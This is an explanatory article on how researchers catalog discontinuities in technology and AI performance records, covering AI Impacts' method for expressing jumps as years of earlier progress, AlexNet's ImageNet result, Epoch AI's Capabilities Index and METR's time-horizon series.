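# Catalogs of discontinuities in AI performance records and how many trace to new methods

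## What a discontinuity is and who has counted them

In the study of technological progress, a discontinuity is a new record far above what the earlier trend predicted. Researchers measure its size by how many years early the record came. A mild example comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association's strength ratings for chess programs. Grace (2020) noted in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the best program's rating rose so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a single point in 2008, four years ahead of the trend, stands out.

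The figure of four years depends on which earlier results set the trend, and a trend drawn through different years might give another number. Nobody can tell the cause from the rating alone, either. Programmers may have found a better way to search for moves, testers may have moved to faster computers, or someone may have brought in a technique that had already worked on another problem.

People count discontinuities because they disagree about whether AI will approach human-level ability gradually or in a leap, and the two possibilities call for different preparations. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected abrupt advances from the history of technology for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020). The frequency of these advances could then serve as a base rate, a starting estimate to adjust with evidence about AI in particular.

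### Benchmarks, records and ratings

A benchmark is a fixed test for AI systems, usually a dataset and a rule for scoring performance on it. In the ImageNet competition, for instance, programs label photographs, and the score is the share they get wrong.

A record series, which many authors call a state-of-the-art curve, keeps only the results that beat everything before them. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, builds one from its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. In the scores behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro holds the record in May 2024 with 132.3 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month later with 130.0, so the series leaves it out even though it beat every other earlier model. The next record came in September, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Only 17 of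 the 149 models in the analysis set a record, so a trend in records can rest on few data points even when the analysis covers many models.

Games need a different yardstick, since a program shows its strength only against opponents. The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, turns game results into a number. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A in one game, with a win worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, is

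E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

FIDE, the International Chess Federation, uses this form in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025). Only the difference between the ratings matters. Equally rated players have an expected score of 0.5 each, a lead of 200 points gives the stronger player about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 10/11, or about 0.91. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* uses odds instead, with a 400-point lead making a player ten times more likely to win than the opponent. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a straight rising line on an Elo chart means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

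Real games can depart from the formula's predictions. FIDE reported that results did not follow the probabilities in its own handbook, and it compressed its rating scale in March 2024 after an analysis in 2023. Ratings also depend on the pool of opponents, so joining two rating lists into one series is risky.

A raw record is the best performance anyone has achieved on any hardware. The chess ratings above are raw records because each belongs to a program running on a particular computer, and a faster computer would raise the rating without any change to the code. Compute-adjusted performance removes the estimated effect of extra computing power, or compares programs at equal computing power. A jump in the raw record may shrink or disappear after this adjustment. If it disappears, the hardware explains the jump and there is no new method to look for.

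An imported method is a technique that had already succeeded in another field before anyone applied it to the one where the record jumped. The clearest example comes from transport. Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, and their speed had risen slowly for about eighty years. Aeroplanes had been improving since 1903, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop until John Alcock and Arthur Brown did it, averaging around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace calculated that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, with enough range, would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. The 1919 flight therefore added sixteen years of aeroplane improvement to the Atlantic record at once.

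Grace left open how often a "new kind of thing" of this sort explains a discontinuity. Her phrase also covers more than "imported method". Nuclear weapons, for example, were a new kind of explosive, but they relied on nuclear fission, which scientists had only recently discovered and which had not been used in another industry.

### Jumps, changes of slope and abilities that appear with scale

A jump raises the level of a series. A change of slope alters how much the series gains in each later year and can happen with or without a jump.

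A technology can make a sudden jump without a lasting acceleration in progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but by Grace's account, some forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. Land speed records showed nearly the reverse. Around the arrival of jet-propelled vehicles, the average yearly gain rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour, yet AI Impacts found no point more than ten years ahead of a linear trend across all the records. A few moderate jumps do appear when the history is split into several shorter trends. Flight airspeed showed both a jump and an acceleration. The British research aircraft Fairey Delta 2 beat the trend by 19 years in 1956, and average yearly gains rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour.

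A discontinuity and a change in the rate of progress may usually occur together. Grace counted 15 trends with a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If the pattern holds, someone who sees a jump should raise their estimate of how fast progress will be in the following years, which matters more than the jump itself.

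In AI data, a jump can be hard to distinguish from a change in slope, and the result depends partly on the choice of curve. For its analysis of the Capabilities Index, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the record series and required them to meet. The best meeting point fell in April 2024, with a slope of about 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Because the lines had to meet, a jump, if one occurred, would appear as a steeper slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for both a jump and a change in slope. It fitted separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to all other models. On three of four measures, including the Capabilities Index, this split predicted later results best, and the reasoning models showed a one-off jump as well as a trend two to three times as fast.

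The size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, 5.9 points above o1-mini, which had come out 96 days earlier. At the older rate of 8.3 points a year, o1 arrived about five months early, which is a modest jump. At the newer rate, which Epoch AI fitted partly to later models, it was about six weeks early, so there was hardly any jump if the slope had already changed by the autumn of 2024.

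Emergent abilities, which appear suddenly as models get larger, differ from discontinuities because they are jumps relative to model size rather than time. For example, small language models might fail almost every three-digit multiplication, while models above a certain size get most of them right. Whether an emergent ability produces a discontinuity depends on release dates. The record jumps if a developer goes from a small model to a very large one within months, but rises gradually if several laboratories take years to work through the sizes in between. A record can also jump without any increase in size, when someone finds a better way to train or use a model. A chart of records over time is therefore not enough to show that an ability is emergent.

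### The catalogs

Here, a catalog is a set of performance series that someone examined for discontinuities using one procedure, stated or informal. The earliest one covered is *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), by Katja Grace, who later reported the AI Impacts findings. She looked at logic solvers, game-playing programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, optimization and machine learning. She asked, among other things, whether progress was smooth or lumpy, and she estimated yearly rates of improvement and how much of the improvement came from faster hardware.

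AI Impacts then defined the terms that this subject still uses. A moderate discontinuity equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and a large one equals at least 100. A robust discontinuity is one that the researchers judged to be a clear break from a well-formed trend. The 2008 chess result equals only four years of progress, so it is not a discontinuity by these definitions. Ten years is a high threshold for AI, where a benchmark may have existed for only two or three years before a given result. Only two of the 38 trends in the catalog, chess ratings and ImageNet error rates, concern AI. The rest range from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis, and the researchers chose them largely because they looked likely to contain jumps.

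Two later catalogs cover far more AI. Both draw on Papers With Code, an online repository of benchmark results. *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) examines which groups of researchers improve the record on 25 well-known benchmarks. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers thousands of benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. It expresses each new record's improvement as a share of the benchmark's total gain from its first result to its last. A step that makes up half of the total gain therefore gets the same value whether it came one month or five years after the previous record.

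Epoch AI's work is the most recent. The method behind its index comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper supported by Google DeepMind. The method puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, and it makes no assumption about how ability grows with time. A scale that assumed smooth growth would tend to hide jumps. The researchers reported that the method could detect rapid accelerations, but in Epoch AI's accompanying post of the same title, they cautioned that real accelerations might be more continuous and would then need other methods.

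| Catalog | Series | Unit for jumps | Information on causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, 2013 | Several measures in six areas of algorithms research | None; yearly rates of improvement | Estimates of the share due to hardware |
| AI Impacts, 2015–2020 | 38 technological trends, two of them in AI | Years of earlier progress | Notes on the circumstances of each jump |
| Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2021 | 25 AI benchmarks with about 2,000 results | Jumps in benchmark performance | The research communities behind the results |
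| Ott and colleagues, 2022 | 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language | Share of a benchmark's total gain | None for individual jumps |
| Epoch AI, 2025–2026 | Four AI capability measures, including one index of 149 models | None in years; fitted slopes and shifts in level | Reasoning models set apart from the rest |

The last column is the weakest. The data of Martínez-Plumed and colleagues can show that a university and a large company jointly set a record, but not where their technique came from. The label "reasoning model" is closer to a method, but Epoch AI pointed out that developers made several changes within the same few months: they used more computing on each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and had models write out intermediate steps. To learn whether a jump followed an imported method, someone has to identify the system that set the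 record and find out where its main technique had worked before.

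## How a jump is converted into years of earlier progress

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives one full set of rules for deciding whether a record jumped. It describes the group's practice in December 2019. Several people had worked on the cases since 2015 with somewhat different methods, and in 2019 they tried to make these consistent.

The researchers find candidates, choose a metric for each and collect the records. They then define the earlier rate of progress, calculate the size of each jump and judge whether it is robust.

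### From a candidate to a series of records

The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of abrupt change, many from readers, friends and people who answered a paid call for examples. Some suggestions named a trend, such as the height of buildings, and others named an invention, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton.

The researchers had to pick a quantity to follow before they could measure an invention's trend. For the cotton gin, they could have followed the pounds of cotton that one worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning it, the number of gins in use or the price of cotton. A jump in one of these may not appear in the others. The choice often depended on which figures they could find.

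The size of a jump can depend on exactly how the metric is defined. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, needed about 16 hours to carry 98 words, while the fastest ships took over a week to cross. AI Impacts tracked the speed of sending a 140-character message and found a jump equal to 2,085 years of earlier progress. By Grace's estimate, though, a ship would have been faster for any message of more than about 1,400 words, so a metric for long documents might have shown no progress.

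In each record series, the team used the highest figures it was confident of. If a source gave a range of 10 to 12, the team entered 10. If it knew only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, it dated the advance to 2015. These cautious entries shrink the jump at that record, but they can enlarge the next one, which is then measured from a lower figure and against a slower earlier rate.

### From a rate to a number of years

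The earlier rate is the average yearly progress between the last record before the one under test and some record before that. If the researchers treat the trend as a straight line, the calculation is

jump in years = (new record − last record) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years elapsed since the last record

In AI Impacts' example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development now raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but it took five, so the record came 95 years early.

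One real example is superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists discovered the first one in 1911, and by 1986 the highest such temperature had risen to 35 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), at an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a ceramic with the formula YBa2Cu3O7 reached 93 kelvin. At the old rate, that gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years. Subtracting the one year that had passed gives the 140 years listed in the AI Impacts catalog.

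For exponential growth, ratios take the place of differences:

jump in years = ln(new record ÷ last record) ÷ g − years elapsed since the last record

Here g is the earlier growth rate, ln(last record ÷ first record) divided by the years between those two records. The calculation for the steamship *Great Eastern* requires this version. AI Impacts had no full series for the world's largest ships, so it used the largest Royal Navy warships as a stand-in. Their tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, grew from 1,522 in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or about 0.43 percent a year. The *Great Eastern* had a tonnage of 22,990 in 1858. At the warships' growth rate, the increase from 3,853 to 22,990 would have taken about 419 years. It took three, so the ship came about 416 years early.

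The navy's record is a reasonable stand-in here. Three years before the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship in the world was only about 4 percent bigger than the largest of these warships, so the record for all ships cannot have been rising much faster.

### The rules that decide the count

The arithmetic is easy, and most disagreement about a jump would be about the earlier rate of progress. To estimate that rate, a researcher at AI Impacts picks the stretch of the series that seems to follow one trend and calculates the average rate between its first and last points, rather than fitting a line through all the points.

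A jump therefore raises the rate used to measure the next one. When the superconductor record reached 93 kelvin, the average rise since 1911 went from 0.41 to about 1.17 kelvin a year. Another material soon reached 105 kelvin, which AI Impacts measured as a jump of 10 years; at the old rate, it would have been nearly 30.

The trend's starting point can matter even more. The Eiffel Tower reached 300 metres in 1889, beating the record of 169 metres that the Washington Monument had set five years earlier. In the series of all-time height records, the trend begins around 10,000 BC and rises by about 1.4 centimetres a year, so the tower came more than 9,000 years early. A second series tracks the tallest freestanding structure still standing at each date. The researchers started a new trend for this series in 1874. The record had risen by 2.2 metres a year since then, so the tower came 54 years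 early.

The researchers also choose the shape of the curve. They assume a trend is linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, lean toward exponential when in doubt, and generally do not search for a better fit. For Royal Navy ships, this approach gives 19 jumps of at least ten years, eleven in tonnage and eight in displacement (the ship's weight). Grace noted that both series looked closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity at a particular date. Measured against a hyperbola, neither series has any jump of that size, and the *Great Eastern*'s jump falls from around 400 years to between 11 and 13.

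After a surprising record, AI Impacts generally keeps the old trend until there have been two discontinuities in a row, then starts a new, faster trend at the third point. In ancient Egypt, five pyramids in succession set the height record within about a century. The catalog lists jumps of more than 1,000 years for the first two, at Djoser and Meidum, and none for the other three. It would probably have listed only one jump if the trend had restarted after the first, and it might have listed five if the trend had never restarted.

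A record also needs at least two earlier ones, because a single point gives no rate. Two points are still little evidence of a trend. The catalog lists Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, as a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, although the earlier trend is based only on a crossing from around the year 1000 and his own first voyage. The researchers left out some other records because they suspected gaps in the earlier data or could not settle on a value.

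Progress that only catches up with the old trend does not count as a jump. If a metric stands still for a century and then gains exactly what the trend would have delivered in that time, the formula gives zero. A record set after a long wait can still be a jump if the old rate was very slow. The Washington Monument was only about nine metres taller than the record Lincoln Cathedral had set in 1311, but at the old rate those nine metres would have taken roughly 680 years. Only 573 years had passed, so the increase counts as a jump of 106 years.

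### Which jumps are robust

Because the formula produces many results of this kind, the last step was for a researcher to judge which jumps were clear breaks from the earlier trend. If a series is short, sparse or noisy, many different lines could fit it, so a jump has to be larger to stand out.

Columbus's voyage, the Washington Monument and argon flashes, a very bright light source from 1943, did not pass, although the argon flashes represented about 1,000 years of progress in light intensity. The history of bridge spans contains eight jumps of ten years or more. Five survive slight changes in how the researchers extend the trend, but Grace considered only the George Washington Bridge in New York to be clearly outside it. "Robust" can therefore mean either surviving such changes or being clearly outside the trend. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes something similar to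 the first meaning in its outline of AI Impacts' selection process, which ends with a filter for jumps that are particularly large and do not depend heavily on the method.

The judgment isn't based on a numerical test, so another researcher could judge differently. Grace expected that more careful work might change one or two entries on her list of ten large robust events. She would have been surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

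### The totals, and how they grew

By April 2020 the catalog covered 38 trends. AI Impacts found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of earlier progress, including 39 equal to at least a hundred years. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, since one event can set a record in several trends. Only 20 of the 88 were robust.

Ten events produced a robust jump of at least a hundred years:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
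- the *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second cable, in 1866
- the first nonstop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range gun of the First World War
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7

Jumps look common or rare depending on the measure. Of the 38 trends, 20 had a jump of ten years or more, and 12 had a large robust one. Yet in an average trend, only 1.4 percent of new data points were large robust jumps, and these accounted for 14 percent of the total progress. When giving an absolute number, Grace preferred to count events rather than jumps, because anyone can add jumps by defining another, nearly identical trend. The researchers looked for abrupt cases, so all of these shares are at best loose upper limits for technology in general.

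Earlier versions gave much smaller totals. In January 2015, Grace (2015) reported only a couple of really big jumps and a couple of smaller ones. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, an article on the paid call for examples, mentions two large cases, nuclear weapons and superconductors. The thresholds of ten and a hundred years were already in use by then. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, written while the investigation was still incomplete, counted around five verified examples and called jumps of more than ten years rare on natural and desirable metrics. A later version of the summary page had 68 jumps in 17 trends.

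The team found more cases over these years, but it also changed its search method. According to Grace, the more systematic calculations revealed many departures that do not look remarkable to the naked eye. The difference between the five early examples and the 88 later ones therefore partly reflects the change in method. The ten large, robust events are closer to what the team was looking for in its early counts.

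### Results by type of metric

AI Impacts sorted its trends by what the metric describes, which could be a basic physical quantity ("technical"), a usable good or service ("product"), a whole industry, or society at large. It also sorted them by how closely the metric captures the purpose of the work. A "feature" is something good that falls well short of the purpose, such as the size of a ship. A "performance proxy" roughly captures the purpose, such as how much cotton one person can clean in a day. A "value proxy" also accounts for costs.

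| Type of metric | Trends | Trends with a jump of 10+ years | Jumps of 10+ years | Jumps of 100+ years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All other types | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the six product performance proxies averaged 0.3. Part of this gap comes from overlapping series. Four trends in the height of structures and two in the size of Royal Navy ships contain 44 jumps, half of the catalog, and the same buildings and ships appear in them repeatedly. If all six of these trends count as product features, the other ten features still average about 2.9 jumps each.

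A plausible reason is that a feature can jump when someone sacrifices other qualities for it. The Paris Gun sent its shells to a height 227 years ahead of the trend, but its builders wanted to hit Paris from 75 miles away. The gun had a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city. Grace thought such a weapon might have been possible for some time without being worth building. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost of a given amount of explosive power.

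The evidence for this pattern is thin, however, because the catalog has only six performance proxies and three value proxies. None of the value proxies has a jump, but the researchers found these especially hard to measure, so they may have missed some. People may also spot abrupt changes in features more easily than in other metrics, in which case the features in the catalog would be unusually prone to jumps.

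By these definitions, whether an AI benchmark is more like a performance proxy or a feature depends on what people want the system to do. A chess rating is a performance proxy, because people write chess programs to win games. The ImageNet error rate was close to a performance proxy for the teams that entered the contest, but labeling single photographs is only a feature for someone who wants a system that understands what happens in a street. A test of three-digit multiplication measures a feature of a language model that people use mostly for other things.

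A benchmark's type can also change while the test stays the same. A new benchmark may measure something that nobody has tried to improve, then become a performance proxy for a research community once many teams compete on it. If the pattern in the table carries over to AI, jumps should be most common on narrow tests of side abilities and least common on measures that developers work toward directly. Grace also expected narrow trends to be jumpy and to average out into smoother ones when combined, but she was not sure that this made sense, and some of her own cases did not fit it.

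### Ten years as a threshold for AI

Neither of the two AI areas in the catalog, chess and image recognition, had a jump as large as ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports a four-year jump. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was three to six years ahead of the trend, depending on how the error rate is expressed. Taken at face value, these results suggest that progress was smoother in AI than in ships or towers.

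On many benchmarks, though, no result could have passed the ten-year threshold. Suppose the highest possible score is 100 and the record has risen from 40 to 60 in two years. The earlier rate is 10 points a year, so even a perfect score would equal only four years of earlier progress, minus the time since the last record. On a two-year series, a ten-year jump is possible only if earlier progress has covered less than about a sixth of the distance from the first score to the maximum.

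A short series can also too easily produce a jump of many years. If the record had risen by one point in its first two years, a ten-point gain in the third would count as 20 years of progress, or 19 after subtracting the year that had passed. But the one-point rise might be due to chance, which would make the rate calculated from it unreliable. AI Impacts would have to decide such a case by judging whether the trend is robust, and a series of two or three results would probably fail that test.

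A jump of a given size also equals fewer years of earlier progress when a field moves fast. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by 15.5 points a year since April 2024, so a model would have to gain more than 155 points at once to come ten years early. The record rose by about 10 points between May and December 2024, which many people regard as a period of rapid progress.

There are still reasons to keep the threshold. AI Impacts wanted to know how often technology makes leaps that would upset people's plans, and a model that arrives four months early may upset very few. Lowering the threshold for AI alone would also make AI harder to compare with other technologies. AI Impacts kept a separate list of notable jumps under ten years, which includes the chess result and AlexNet.

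One alternative is to divide each jump by the length of the trend before it, from the first earlier record to the last. The comparison then looks very different:

| Record | Jump in years | Length of earlier trend in years | Jump ÷ length |
|---|---|---|---|
| YBa2Cu3O7 superconductor, 1987 | 140 | 75 | 1.9 |
| Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 | 19 | 52 | 0.4 |
| Best chess program, 2008 | 4 | 23 | 0.2 |
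| AlexNet, 2012 | 3 to 6 | 1 | 3 to 6 |

By this measure AlexNet ranks above a superconductor on the list of ten great jumps, and the chess result is still small. However, short series tend to get higher ratios. AlexNet's high value depends on one interval, between the best results of 2010 and 2011, and a slightly better result in either year would have changed it substantially.

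## Estimating the earlier trend from a few results

The ImageNet contest had run only twice before AlexNet entered in 2012, so the earlier trend consists of two winning results. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014) lists every team's scores. A program could name five categories for each photograph and made an error if none was correct. The best error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. AlexNet, entered under the team name SuperVision, had an error rate of 16.4 percent.

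### AlexNet on three scales

The record had improved by 2.4 percentage points in the year before AlexNet. At that rate, AlexNet's gain of 9.4 points would have taken 3.9 years. It took one year, so AlexNet came 2.9 years early, which AI Impacts rounds to three.

AI Impacts doubted that error rates fall in a straight line, because going from 50 to 49 percent should be easier than going from 2 to 1 percent, so it repeated the calculation on two other scales. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal percentage cuts in the error rate, AlexNet comes 4.1 years early. The other scale uses the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the average number of photographs per mistake. That number rose from 3.55 to 3.88 between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet raised it to 6.10, which is 5.7 years early. Two earlier results are too few to determine which scale is right, because any two points lie on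 a straight line on all three scales.

The answer depends at least as much on the 2011 result. The table shows how many years early AlexNet would have been if that year's winner had done one point better or worse.

| Scale | 2011 error of 24.8% | 2011 error of 25.8% (actual) | 2011 error of 26.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 2.2 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
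| Reciprocal of the error rate | 3.2 | 5.7 | 11.8 |

If the 2011 winner had done slightly worse, AlexNet would have passed the ten-year threshold on one of the three scales, and AI Impacts would have had another discontinuity to list.

A difference of one percentage point is small in this contest. In the official 2012 ImageNet results, the second-placed team's four entries differed mainly in how they combined scores from similar image features, and their error rates ranged from 26.2 to 27.0 percent. The organizers also changed some of the categories between years, so part of the difference between winners from different years may come from that change.

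The earlier rate also depends on who took part. Eleven teams entered in 2010 and only four in 2011, and the 2010 winner, a team led by NEC Labs America, did not return. The 2011 winner, Xerox Research Centre Europe, had come second in 2010 with an error of 33.6 percent. If NEC had never entered, the record would have improved by 7.8 points between the two contests, and AlexNet would have been only two and a half months early on raw error. That rate is probably too high an estimate of how fast a record improves, because a team behind the leader can catch up with methods others have already shown to work.

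Other evidence suggests that 2.4 points a year is too high as well. The second-best team in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's. Without AlexNet, the record would not have improved that year, and its average improvement since 2010 would have been 1.2 points a year. At that rate, AlexNet was 6.8 years early.

The Toronto team also submitted a version trained on additional ImageNet photographs, which reached 15.3 percent. Using that result would raise the three original estimates to 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years. The choice of entry therefore affects the estimates less than a one-point change in the 2011 result would.

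### The largest jump that a test allows

An entry with no errors in 2012 would have gained 25.8 points. At 2.4 points a year, that equals 10.75 years of progress, or 9.75 after subtracting the year that had passed. No entrant could have reached ten years on raw error, so we can't judge how unusual AlexNet was from its failure to do so.

In general, if a steady trend has lasted T years and covered a fraction f of the distance from the first score to a perfect one, the largest possible jump is

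largest jump in years = T × (1 − f) ÷ f − years elapsed since the last record

For ImageNet, T is one year and f is 2.4 ÷ 28.2, or about 0.085. A longer history leaves room for a larger discontinuity. If a trend took twenty years to cover half the distance to a perfect score, that score could come up to twenty years early.

The other two scales have no such limit, because the logarithm and the reciprocal grow in magnitude without bound as the error rate approaches zero. To come ten years early, a program would have needed an error rate of 9.7 percent if progress is measured on the logarithmic scale, or 13.3 percent on the reciprocal scale. Clarifai, the winner in 2013, reached 11.7 percent. If it had appeared a year earlier, it would have counted as a jump of 8 years on the logarithmic scale and 13 on the reciprocal scale.

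### Why the uncertainty is lopsided

Because the gain is divided by the earlier rate, errors of the same size above and below that rate change the result by different amounts. Suppose AlexNet's gain is exactly 9.4 points and the true earlier rate is between 1.4 and 3.4 points a year. The gain then equals between 2.8 and 6.7 years of progress. The middle rate of 2.4 gives 3.9 years, so the range extends 1.1 years below this estimate and 2.8 years above it.

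An error in the last record before the jump matters more because both the earlier rate and the size of the gain depend on that record. If the 2011 result had been worse, the earlier rate would have been slower and AlexNet's gain larger, and both changes would have increased the number of years by which AlexNet came early. If the 2011 winner had scored 28.1 percent, the earlier rate would have been 0.1 points a year and AlexNet would have come 116 years early, enough for a large discontinuity. With any result above 28.2 percent, there would have been no new record in 2011 and no earlier rate to calculate.

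When the plausible rates include zero, the size of the jump has no upper bound. Averaging over these rates does not help much, because a few values close to zero dominate the result. A researcher can instead convert the jump using the lowest and highest plausible rates separately and report both answers.

These errors do not cancel out when someone counts jumps across many short series. An earlier rate that is too low by chance can make an ordinary improvement look like decades of progress, but one that is too high can remove only the few years of progress that the improvement represents. Short series should therefore produce too many large jumps if their scores have no ceiling and too few if they have one. AI Impacts judges which jumps are robust, which guards against the excess but cannot recover jumps that a ceiling has hidden.

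### Endpoints and fitted lines

The usual alternative to AI Impacts' endpoint rate is regression, which fits a line to all the results by minimizing their squared distances from it. In a short series, using all the results adds surprisingly little.

Suppose each result has an independent random error with standard deviation σ and the series lasts T years. The standard error of the rate, which is a measure of its typical error, is then

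from the endpoints: 1.41 × σ ÷ T

from a regression on n evenly spaced results: √(12(n − 1) ÷ (n(n + 1))) × σ ÷ T

With three evenly spaced results, the two methods give the same rate, because the middle result doesn't affect the slope of the fitted line. With ten results, regression reduces the error by about 30 percent. Doubling the time the series covers halves the error with either method, so a few results over ten years can give a more accurate rate than a dozen over two. Real records do not quite meet the assumption of independent errors, because a record can only move in one direction and a lucky result stands until someone beats it.

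The two methods also measure a jump from different starting points. AI Impacts measures from the last record. If that record was half a year ahead of the trend, the next jump seems half a year smaller. A researcher who uses regression can measure from the fitted line instead. But after one real jump, later records may all lie above the old line, and the researcher could count the same jump several times.

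### Lines with a break

Both methods assume that the earlier rate was constant. A researcher who suspects a change of slope can fit a line with a break, as Epoch AI did for its Capabilities Index:

score = a + b × t + c × (t − t₀) after the break, and a + b × t before it

Here t is time, t₀ is the date of the break and c is the change in the yearly rate. The model has two more adjustable numbers than a single line, so it always fits at least as well. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, penalizes this extra freedom. For lines fitted by least squares, it is

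BIC = n × ln(S ÷ n) + k × ln(n)

where n is the number of results, S is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of adjustable quantities. The model with the lower value wins. In a series of 17 records, a break has to reduce the squared errors by about 28 percent to make up for its two extra quantities. In a series of six, it has to reduce them by about 45 percent.

Even with this penalty, a break model can fit a jump as a steeper slope. The risk is greatest when the break falls just before the newest record, because the second line can then pass exactly through that record, however high it is. Only later results can distinguish a jump from a faster trend, and in AlexNet's case the answer depends on the scale. On raw error, Clarifai's gain in 2013 was 4.7 points, half of AlexNet's, which looks like a jump followed by somewhat faster progress. On the reciprocal scale, Clarifai's gain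 was slightly larger than AlexNet's, which looks like a new, much steeper trend that began in 2012.

Teams also changed their methods. Russakovsky and colleagues report that most entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, the type of neural network behind AlexNet. The contest drew 24 teams that year, more than in the previous three years combined. Having more teams could have sped up progress by itself, so the later results do not isolate the effect of the method.

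### METR's series of task lengths

METR, a research organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, publishes a longer and more recent series. It gives each model the same collection of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time a human expert needs for each task. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, so a model that writes software in minutes can have a horizon of several hours.

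Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so METR describes the trend by its doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) replaced its collection of 170 tasks with one of 228. The doubling time was about 197 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. For models before 2023, METR had to carry over estimates from the older collection.

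OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025, and its successor GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August, 113 days later. That is 0.82 of a doubling. Whether GPT-5 was early depends on the start year, and also on which collection of tasks METR used:

| Start of trend | Doubling time, old tasks | GPT-5, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | GPT-5, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 5 days late | 197 days | 49 days early |
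| 2023 | 165 days | 21 days late | 131 days | 5 days late |
| 2024 | 109 days | 53 days late | 89 days | 40 days late |

On the old tasks, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, a smaller gap between the two models. METR attributed most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs.

These doubling times are not strictly earlier rates, because METR's fits include GPT-5 and some later models. AI Impacts' endpoint method avoids this problem. With that method, the doubling time from the first version of GPT-4 (March 2023, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes) to o3 was about 150 days, which makes GPT-5 ten days early. Starting instead from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released only 51 days before o3, gives a doubling time of about 50 days and makes GPT-5 ten weeks late. All of these estimates place GPT-5 within about ten weeks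 of the trend. They do not settle whether it was early or late, but they rule out a jump of even half a year if the measured horizons are roughly right.

### How well METR knows each horizon

The individual horizons are far less certain than a chart of the trend may suggest. In January, METR's 95 percent interval was 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and 74 to 201 minutes for o3. Both models attempted the same tasks, so they probably share some of the error, and METR may know the difference between them more precisely than the overlapping intervals imply. Still, *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that the series cannot distinguish between models over short periods. It considers Claude 3.5 Sonnet obviously more capable than GPT-4, for example, although their intervals overlap substantially. One of the main researchers behind the series has also warned that many people overstate its precision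 (METR, 2026).

After the January release, METR found that its fitting procedure had mistakenly included a penalty that made every success curve slightly too flat. This raised the horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had a smaller effect on earlier language models. It should therefore have lengthened the doubling times somewhat. If it lowered GPT-5's horizon by 10 percent relative to o3's, that would account for about 30 of the 49 days by which GPT-5 was early.

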